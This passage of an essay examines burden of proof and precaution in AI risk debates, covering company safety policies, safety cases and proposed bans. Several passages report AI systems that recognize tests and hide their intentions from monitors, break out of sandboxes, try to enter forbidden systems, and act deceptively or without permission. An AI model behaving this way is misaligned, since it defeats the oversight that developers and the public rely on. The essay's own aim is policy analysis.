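In a second example, a patient suffers harm and sues his doctor. The law makes doctors liable unless they can show that they were not negligent, which they can do by showing that they followed the medical guidelines. Nobody can establish whether this doctor followed them, so she loses. The court is unsure of the crucial fact in both cases, but the law requires the doctor, unlike the woman who shot the robber, to persuade the court.

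Calegari and Sartor turn this reasoning into a formal model with two stages. The first stage uses only the evidence to mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The second rejects any undecided argument whose side bears the burden of persuasion. The burden covers every step of an argument, so doubt about the reliability of a witness the prosecutors rely on is enough to defeat them. Anyone who bears the burden will therefore struggle to win with a long chain of premises.

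In this model, a court can find the doctor negligent and still be unsure whether she followed the guidelines, because the burden of persuasion determines the verdict without adding evidence. A judge who thought there was an even chance that she had followed them should still think so after ruling against her. A future patient judging how careful she is should rely on that estimate rather than the verdict.

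People arguing about AI often forget that an unproven claim isn't necessarily false. Depending on who bears the burden of proof, a rule may stop a company from releasing a system because the company can't prove it safe, or allow the release because critics can't prove it dangerous. Neither result shows whether the system is safe. A failed attempt at proof can be evidence, but it is equally good evidence whichever side bears the burden.

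The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion could also fall on different sides in a dispute over AI. Companies hold the models, the test results and the training records, and outsiders can produce little evidence without them. A government could therefore require companies to produce the evidence but leave the burden of persuasion on whoever wants a ban.

### Presumptions

A presumption is a claim that people treat as true until someone gives a good enough reason to reject it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever disputes it. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century English clergyman and logician, made the idea central to the study of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric*. He compared a presumption to ground that one side already occupies, and he held that existing institutions, including the Church, and prevailing opinions have a presumption in their favor. At least one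 critic has accused him of designing the system to protect his own religious beliefs.

The philosopher Douglas Walton treated presumptions as a practical way to proceed when people lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. Someone who finds an old rifle in an attic, for example, should handle it as if it were loaded until she has checked. She doesn't have to believe that it is loaded. She may think there is only a 1% chance, but the extra care takes almost no effort, and treating a loaded rifle as unloaded could kill someone.

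Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, doubt that ordinary arguments need a burden of proof like the one in law. Courts have to make a practical decision, but people in a critical discussion often want only to raise or lower their confidence in a claim, and then it may not matter whether that confidence passes a threshold such as reasonable doubt. An argument that raises a probability from 1% to 2% would lose in any court, even though it doubles the probability. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that courts have learned a great deal from long practice with burdens of proof, and that a model of everyday argument can borrow from them even though legal and everyday argument differ in some ways.

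Disputes over catastrophes involve both estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. A reader who only wants to know how likely extinction is can adjust their estimate in response to each argument without asking who has to prove what. A legislature voting on a bill needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, because the bill will either pass or fail.

### Three rules and how rewording defeats them

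People usually justify a burden of proof with one of three rules, which place it on whoever makes an assertion, whoever wants to change the status quo, or whoever imposes a risk on others. Each rule can put the burden on either side of the AI dispute, depending on the wording of the question.

| The burden falls on whoever | Wording that puts it on those who warn | Wording that puts it on developers |
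|---|---|---|
| makes an assertion | "AI will kill everyone" | "This system is safe to release" |
| wants to change the status quo | Companies are building more capable AI, and critics want them to stop | People live without superintelligence, and companies want to build it |
| imposes a risk on others | A ban could deprive sick people of cures that AI would have found | A superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the gamble |

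The rule that whoever asserts something must prove it works well when one person claims to have seen a unicorn and another doubts it. It requires Soares to prove that extinction is the most likely outcome. But if a company calls a system safe and a critic says only that nobody knows whether it is, the company has made the stronger claim and has more to prove. When both sides give probabilities, the rule doesn't settle who has to prove their case, because putting the risk at 0.12% is as definite a claim as putting it at 20%. That leaves only the modest principle that anyone who wants to convince others owes them reasons.

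Whately's rule about the status quo requires people to agree what the status quo is. If a country bans nuclear tests, those who want to resume testing have to make the case, and if it conducts them, those who want to stop do. With AI, the status quo could mean the current practice of building systems that nobody has lived with before, or the world as it is now, which that practice changes. The usual reason for favouring the status quo is that people have lived with it and know roughly how it affects them. This supports continuing to use existing AI systems, but not building much more capable ones. The rule also rewards speed, since a company that releases a system before anyone objects can later defend it as part of the status quo.

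The rule about imposing risks seems best suited to catastrophes, since nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. Its defenders often add that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But banning something is also an action, as the philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If a ban meant to protect people causes deaths, the government has done harm, so the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it may count against the ban.

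The philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argue that good reasons for an unequal burden are much rarer than people suppose. For AI, at least, choosing one of these three rules doesn't provide such a reason, because a person also has to choose a wording. The rule about risks raises a more useful question, which is how much harm each side would cause if it were wrong.

### Unequal costs of error

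In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price argues for unequal burdens of proof using two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending one real heart-attack patient home could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

We can calculate the standard of proof from how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. At a 95% chance of guilt, convicting has an expected harm of 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, and acquitting has an expected harm of 0.95, so the court should convict. The two harms are equal when the chance of guilt is 10 in 11, so the standard of proof is about 91%. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, then by the same calculation doctors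 should treat anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one.

Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks public debate lacks a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation" for this principle, and he suggests his title.

#### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather the night before had impaired the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues concluded that it would be too cold to fly safely. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, and one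 asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

Boisjoly and his colleagues had data that pointed to danger but could not prove that the seals would fail, and they had to convince officials who wanted to fly. If NASA had instead treated the shuttle as unsafe until someone showed otherwise, the same data would have been enough to stop the launch.

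The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, asked NASA engineers for their own estimates and got about 1 in 100. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights is 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'. The loss therefore favoured the engineers' figure by a ratio of almost 900, or nearly ten bits of evidence, but nobody can settle a dispute about extinction by waiting to see whether it happens.

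Price acknowledges other differences between *Challenger* and AI. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that worry people most. NASA and Thiokol also had procedures for hearing their engineers' warnings, even though those procedures failed, and Price thought nothing similar existed for AI. He answers the complaint that estimates for AI are only opinions by noting that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely work with rough judgments from experts. That is true, but the engineers had data on real seals, so their estimates had a much firmer basis than anyone's estimate of the risk from a superintelligence.

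#### *Nature*'s editorial

Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on the harm AI was already doing. The editorial called warnings of extinction fearmongering and suggested that they helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation.

Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger of AI with the confidence that such high stakes require, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell shared the concern. He takes no side on how dangerous AI is. He expects people who warn of disasters to have their motives attacked, because their warnings are unwelcome, and he thinks decision makers should disregard the attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. He also sees no need to choose between present and future harms, since regulation has to deal with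 both.

The editors could reply that attention is limited, and that time spent on extinction takes time away from present harms. Price concedes that people have to choose how to spend their time and money. But his criticism holds, because an editor can think present harms deserve more attention without calling concern about extinction fearmongering.

#### Taking a risk seriously and refusing to run it

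Price's principle is hard to dispute when it concerns which risks to take seriously, because paying attention to a risk takes little effort. Later he uses it to set a more demanding standard, suggesting the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights as a crude upper bound on the risk of extinction that people should accept from AI. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights.

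Nobody in the dispute thinks AI is known to be safe enough to meet Price's limit. Even the median sceptic's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, 0.12%, is 12,000 times the limit. The limit also leaves out the risks that people would face without AI. Suppose an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone but would remove a two-in-a-million chance that an engineered virus would do so. Price's limit would rule the system out, although people would be safer with it. If one kind of error would do more harm than the other, that justifies an unequal burden of proof only after someone has counted the harms on both sides, including the dangers that a precaution creates.

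### The precautionary principle

Environmental campaigners had faced the same problem for decades. California's environmental protection agency (CalEPA 2003) included in an appendix a text criticizing the usual practice of presuming chemicals safe until the public proves them dangerous. The campaigners responded with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm.

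The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone. IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) goes further. It calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public.

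The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener supports putting the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity because they are best placed to produce information about it, though he warns that this could lead to overregulation. Cass Sunstein, also a legal scholar, reports Wiener's view in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and adds that everything depends on what the proponents have to show. A company might be able to show that a new pesticide does more good than harm, but not that it poses no appreciable risk.

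#### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, and he cites a 1998 survey to show that they are not obvious to everyone. Nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Sunstein rejects the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

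He objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown, but it may lead a country to burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs but delay drugs that would have saved them. A ban on genetically modified crops guards against unknown harms, but it could deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food.

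Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at one risk at a time. They also dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, and tend to assume nature is benign. A new technology's dangers therefore seem more real to them than the deaths it might prevent.

The objection applies to AI. If a possible catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, then the strong principle forbids building AI, because it might kill everyone, and also forbids not building it, because people might die in a pandemic that AI would have stopped. Sunstein's argument shows that the strong principle can't help anyone choose between these dangers, but not that they are equally large.

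#### Steel's reply

Steel thinks that earlier defences of the principle fail. Some philosophers would apply it only when the evidence of harm passes a fixed minimum. But the evidence that a precaution causes harm may pass the same minimum, and then the principle again recommends both options. Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and imposes very little burden, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution in such cases. A pause in AI development wouldn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because it would be burdensome and might not work.

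In Steel's account, a precautionary rule has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm is, how good the evidence for it is, and what precaution to take. People may adjust these to fit the case, but the result must be proportional, which involves two requirements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the cheaper precautions among those that pass the consistency test.

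Climate change illustrates this answer to Sunstein. Steel argues that warming could seriously harm many millions of people, which he considers a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he doesn't consider a catastrophe. A rule that restricts activities that could plausibly lead to catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

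Applied to AI, Steel's test favours modest precautions and makes drastic ones much harder to justify. Requiring companies to test a system before they release it passes, because it has no obvious route to catastrophe. A worldwide ban on AI research might fail, because enforcing it could plausibly start a war between major powers. The ban's supporters would have to show that this route to catastrophe is too implausible to count, or adopt a rule that demands better evidence of danger and then show that AI meets it.

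A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that Steel never makes clear what a catastrophe is, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This is a serious gap, because the test depends on whether the side effects of a precaution count as catastrophic. The reviewer also worries about double counting. Steel would let scientists consider the seriousness of a harm when deciding how much evidence to require. If regulators then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' report, the same harm counts twice.

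Preferring cheaper measures for the sake of efficiency doesn't settle how much extra safety is worth paying for, and a cheap precaution may remove only a little of the danger. Deciding how much to pay requires a calculation that includes the probability of the catastrophe.

### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*pL*, plus the cost *C*. The precaution is worth taking if the second total is smaller:

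(1 − *r*)*pL* + *C* < *pL*

which simplifies to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*)

Suppose the loss is 10,000 units and a precaution would halve the risk. For precautions of different costs, the table compares the formula's results with the two median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's project.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if the risk is above | For someone at 0.12% | For someone at 20% |
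|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 2% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 40% | No | No |

Although their estimates are far apart, these two people disagree only about precautions that cost between 6 and 1,000 units. They can agree to adopt any that cost less and reject any that cost more without settling how likely the catastrophe is.

The formula also explains Sunstein's suggestion that, under the weak version of the principle, the response should match the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Research usually costs far less than controls, so a much lower probability of harm is enough to justify it, provided it would help reduce the risk.

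The same calculation can include his objection that precautions carry risks of their own. Suppose the cheapest precaution in the table has a 0.1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. That adds an expected loss of 10 units, ten times its price, so the total cost is 11 and the threshold rises from 0.02% to 0.22%. The person at 0.12% would now reject it.

The share of the risk that a precaution removes can matter just as much. If one company slows down while its rivals carry on, it may remove 1% of the risk rather than half. A precaution costing 1 unit would then be worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%. Two people could agree about the danger and the cost and still disagree about whether the company should slow down, if only one of them expects its rivals to follow.

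The formula works only if people can express every burden and loss in the same units. Anyone who counts all the people who might ever live can make *L* so large that almost any precaution passes, which leads back to Pascal's mugging. The formula also treats the decision as final, although people can often start with a modest precaution, learn from it, and decide about a more demanding one later. Proceeding in stages is harder if the danger could arrive before the evidence does.

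Within those limits, a threshold replaces the vague demand for "strong evidence" with a definite one. The threshold for the precaution costing 100 units is 2%, and which side has to do the persuading depends on the listener's prior. If the listener starts at 0.12%, the precaution's supporters need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 17. Opponents need a ratio of about 12 in the other direction to persuade someone who starts at 20% to reject it.

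### Whether to stop talking about burdens

If a prior and a threshold determine who must prove what, and to what standard, people could argue about those and drop the burden of proof altogether. One proposal is to replace "the burden of proof is on you" with "my prior is this, and here is why". Suppose someone says supporters of vaccination have to prove their case because putting something in your body is unusual. He has chosen a reference class, things that people put in their bodies, without saying so, and has excused himself from giving evidence. If he says instead that his prior for such things is low, others can ask whether a better reference class exists.

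The same change would improve arguments about a pause in AI development. People could discuss whether to compare AI with earlier technologies, compare it with an approaching meteor, or start from a survey of experts, instead of disputing which side has to prove its case. They would probably still disagree, but each side could give reasons for its choice.

Defenders of the phrase "burden of proof" answer that talking about priors instead makes it too easy to avoid an argument. A person who claims to have seen a unicorn could reply that his prior for unicorns is high, as if that made his belief as good as anyone else's. Telling him he has the burden of proof means he must offer a lot of evidence before anyone should believe him. This is a fair point about unicorns because nearly everyone already gives them a very low prior, but there is no such agreement about AI.

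Institutions have a better reason to keep the burden of proof. A court has to convict or acquit, and an agency has to approve or refuse an application, even if its officials have different priors. They might agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether the evidence meets it. With a default, they can still reach a decision, and if they publish it in advance, everyone knows what evidence to bring. Doing nothing is also a default, and an agency that never discusses which default to use has adopted that one without comparing the harm from each kind of mistake.

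The default also affects how much evidence there will be. If an agency refuses permission until a company shows that its system is safe enough, the company has a reason to pay for tests. If the agency allows anything not shown to be dangerous, the company may be better off not running a test that could reveal a danger.

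## How AI rules and company policies assign the burden

Laws and company policies on AI rarely mention a burden of proof, but they assign one by determining what happens to a new AI system when nobody can show whether it is dangerous or safe. Some rules let the company release it as planned, while others forbid anyone to build it.

| Rule | If nobody can show danger or safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
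| Governments need evidence of added danger before they restrict a system | The company releases it | A strict marginal-risk test |
| Companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The company releases it, and outsiders learn more about it | California's SB 53 |
| Stronger safeguards apply until the company rules out a danger | The company releases it with the safeguards | Claude Opus 4 |
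| The company must argue convincingly that the system is safe enough | The system waits | Safety cases |
| Nobody may build the system until scientists agree that it is safe | Nobody builds it | The Statement on Superintelligence |

### Safeguards for dangers that nobody can rule out

Many AI companies promise stronger protection for models with certain dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies. Most of them define thresholds for these capabilities, and companies test their models to check whether they have reached the thresholds.

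Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Doubt therefore led to stronger safeguards, whereas the company would have benefited from any doubt if safeguards started only when a test showed that a model had crossed the threshold.

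The second condition mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests that stand in for parts of that work, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tried. These results did not show that it had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic was still evaluating whether the model needed the stronger safeguards but could not rule it out, so the company released the model with them.

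The safeguards included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. They required a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic could remove them if it later found the model was below the threshold. By the action threshold described earlier, a small probability of danger can justify precautions with such limited drawbacks, but a much higher probability would be needed to justify cancelling the model.

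"We cannot rule it out" is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and that testers never clear a dangerous model but also fail to clear 30% of harmless ones. Failing to clear a model then raises the probability that it is dangerous from 5% to only about 15%. Anthropic noted that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, so testers will often fail to clear harmless models just below it.

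A trigger like this also needs a definition of what the company has to rule out. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, but its policy contained no public definition of that level, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had ruled anything out. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

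#### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking. By December 2025 it was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to a brief Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the next level, Critical, also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

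On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused any internal use of Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

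Further tests settled the question within 25 days. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them, and OpenAI concluded that it was Critical. If the company had waited for that result, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls. We can't tell from one case how often these precautions turn out to be necessary, but it shows that a danger can be confirmed soon after testers fail to rule it out.

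After that finding, OpenAI had the burden of proving that its safeguards were good enough, but it also decided whether it had met that burden. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI relied on further layers of safeguards to catch the rest, and judged the combination sufficient for release. Under its framework, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

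#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's old policy promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If nobody could show that the safeguards were adequate, the company was supposed to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge and rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, as Semafor and Transformer reported at the time. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

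When proof is missing, whether a company has to stop now depends on how far behind its rivals are. A serious argument for this rule is that one company's pause may remove very little risk if others carry on. But if every company adopted the rule, at most one could ever have to stop, and in a close race none would. Even if all the companies preferred a general pause, the rule would give none of them a reason to go first.

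Anthropic can still choose to pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A voluntary delay may protect people as well as a mandatory one while it lasts, but outsiders can't rely on a company to choose another.

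### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. Some industries adopted the method after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies could follow every design rule without thinking hard about whether the result was safe. Nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms now use it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues worked out how the method could apply to the most capable AI systems in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They start by assuming that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't.

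#### From claim to decision

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to anyone with a free account. It first states the conditions its case covers, such as who will have access and how much the model may improve before the company must write a new case.

It then makes a claim about the outcome. In an illustration by Buhl and her co-authors, the claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Claiming that the company ran all the recommended tests would not be enough, because a model can go through every test and still be dangerous.

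The arguments come next and break the claim into smaller ones. The company might make an inability argument, which says that the model can't do serious harm even if it tries, and divide that into separate claims about weapons, hacking and so on. If the model is too capable for that, the company can argue instead that controls would stop the model from doing harm, that the model reliably doesn't cause harm, or that other AI systems have checked it and can be trusted. Buhl and her co-authors expected early cases to rely on inability and later ones to need the alternatives, which had no established methods in 2024. OpenAI gave up the inability argument for hacking when it declared Astra Critical.

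The company supports each of the smaller claims with evidence, including test results, reports from outside attackers and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release. It also has to explain why the evidence is relevant. A low score on a biology exam, for instance, supports an inability argument only if the exam measures skills that an attacker would need.

Finally, a reviewer, ideally independent of the company, checks whether the smaller claims would establish the main one if true, and whether the evidence supports those smaller claims. The reviewer then reports to whoever makes the decision, though a regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

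Buhl and her co-authors think safety cases suit AI better than detailed rules, because companies know more about their models than regulators do and any fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. They acknowledge that rules are easier for the public to check and for regulators to enforce consistently. They also cite critics who warn that safety cases can create false confidence, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about using safety cases for AI is still at an early stage.

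The one-in-ten-million target is hard for a safety case to meet because, as discussed earlier, the case itself may have a hidden flaw. If one safety case in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a flawed case leaves a 1% yearly chance of the disaster, the overall risk is about one in 100,000 a year. That is 100 times the target, however good the argument looks.

#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, a goal that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's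 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, had already committed the company to a similar "affirmative case" about models that pursue goals of their own.

Applying the requirement to training matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, however, that the September guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment. OpenAI wanted companies to avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize that someone is testing them, and keep records that an agent can't alter.

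IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a review in which several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. This rule assigns the burden of proof unusually clearly, since it stops the run before anyone knows whether the alert is serious.

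Giving each manager a veto also raises the standard of proof. Suppose each of three managers overlooks a fatal flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound case 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will miss a fatal flaw about 3% of the time, but at least one will reject a sound case 27% of the time. In practice, they read the same document and work for the same company, so they will tend to overlook the same flaws.

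By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before the public can use it. The company names its own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board as overseeing these decisions. This falls short of the independent review that Buhl and her co-authors had in mind. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought full adoption would be a huge improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could compare the companies' safety cases, though it would be assessing the companies that founded it.

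The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which he discusses, is a poor test of where OpenAI puts the burden of proof. Researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. A company might hold back a model with such evidence against it even under a rule that favoured release. A better test would be a model that had no such known faults but that nobody could show was safe.

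#### Adding up weak arguments for safety

Companies usually rely on several imperfect safeguards. If a model attempts something catastrophic once a year and each safeguard stops nine attempts in ten, seven safeguards that fail independently would reduce the yearly risk to one in ten million. Weak arguments for safety can therefore add up to a strong case, as weak arguments for danger can.

Dependence limits safeguards in the same way. If there is a 1% chance each year that a common weakness defeats every safeguard, the risk can't fall below 1% a year, whether there are seven or 70.

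A model that recognizes tests and hides its intentions could make two of the arguments for its safety fail together. It would behave well in alignment tests and leave nothing suspicious in the written reasoning that the monitors read. A sandbox, which cuts the model off from the internet, complements those tests better than monitoring does because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals. Sandboxes can fail too, as one did in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of them to find the gaps.

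Test results alone can't establish very small risks either. In OpenAI's simulations of the conditions behind that attack, the earlier model tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by Laplace's rule of succession, even 100 clean tests would leave about a 1% chance of an attempt in the next one. A model that recognized the tests could also pass them all. Several weak arguments may therefore be enough to show that a model is safer than the last one, or to justify a limited trial behind good barriers, but they are nowhere near enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is one in ten million.

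### Prohibition until scientists agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further than any safety case. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. The ban would therefore remain in place if nobody could show whether developing superintelligence was dangerous or safe.

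The ban would not apply to existing systems, but the standard of proof for superintelligence would be extremely high. Consensus is harder to reach than a majority, because a determined minority can prevent it. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their views, so consensus could take a very long time. The second condition is separate, because people who believe superintelligence would be safe might still not want to live with it.

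Critics object that nobody can prove a machine safe before building it, so a temporary ban would become permanent. They also object that enforcement might require governments to monitor research everywhere, or leave one government in control of the technology, and that a ban would delay any benefits of superintelligence. The signatories can answer the first objection by saying that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, and that if safety is impossible to establish, that is hardly a reason to go ahead. The second objection is harder to answer because the statement is short and contains no plan for enforcement. Supporters have to compare the danger of superintelligence with the danger of whatever institution would prevent it.

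OpenAI uses similar language about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company says that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choice. This condition has little force until someone decides who will judge whether it has been met.

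A later proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, comes closer to a rule. InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026 that they want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and people could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a model with exactly the right goals could escape human control if its abilities grew far beyond what people can understand.

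Under the proposal, the company would have to stop development at each of a series of limits until it made a new safety case. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The company would therefore bear the burden of proof only after its own measurements showed that it had reached a limit.

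### Evidence-based policy and marginal risk

Some researchers think AI rules should wait for better evidence, or at least follow the evidence closely. In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors argued for basing AI policy on scientific evidence and emphasized marginal risk, the danger that an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to make a poison but any search engine does the same, the model adds little danger, and restricting it would protect hardly anyone.

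Anthropic applied this idea to Opus 4. The model's safeguards target help with weapons that goes beyond what people could get without language models. Anthropic didn't design them to block the chemical formula for sarin, which is easy to find.

The test is useful for assessing misuse, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the models already on sale. A regulator who compares each model with the previous one may approve ten in a row, by which time an attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Comparing every model with a world without AI would capture the total increase, but at some point restricting one more model would no longer help, because the others would remain available.

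The baseline risk of a takeover by AI systems is close to zero, since nothing else could cause one. Nearly all the risk is therefore marginal, and the test doesn't help anyone estimate it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating favours inaction. The available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems and researchers find it easier to study measurable harms that have happened before. A high standard of evidence would therefore neglect unprecedented harms most of all, even if they were just as likely as familiar ones. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, such as registration of models, independent assessments and incident reports.

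Bommasani and his co-authors also want governments to create evidence rather than wait for it, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. So both papers support putting the burden of producing evidence on companies, and these measures are modest enough that even a quite low probability of catastrophe would justify them.

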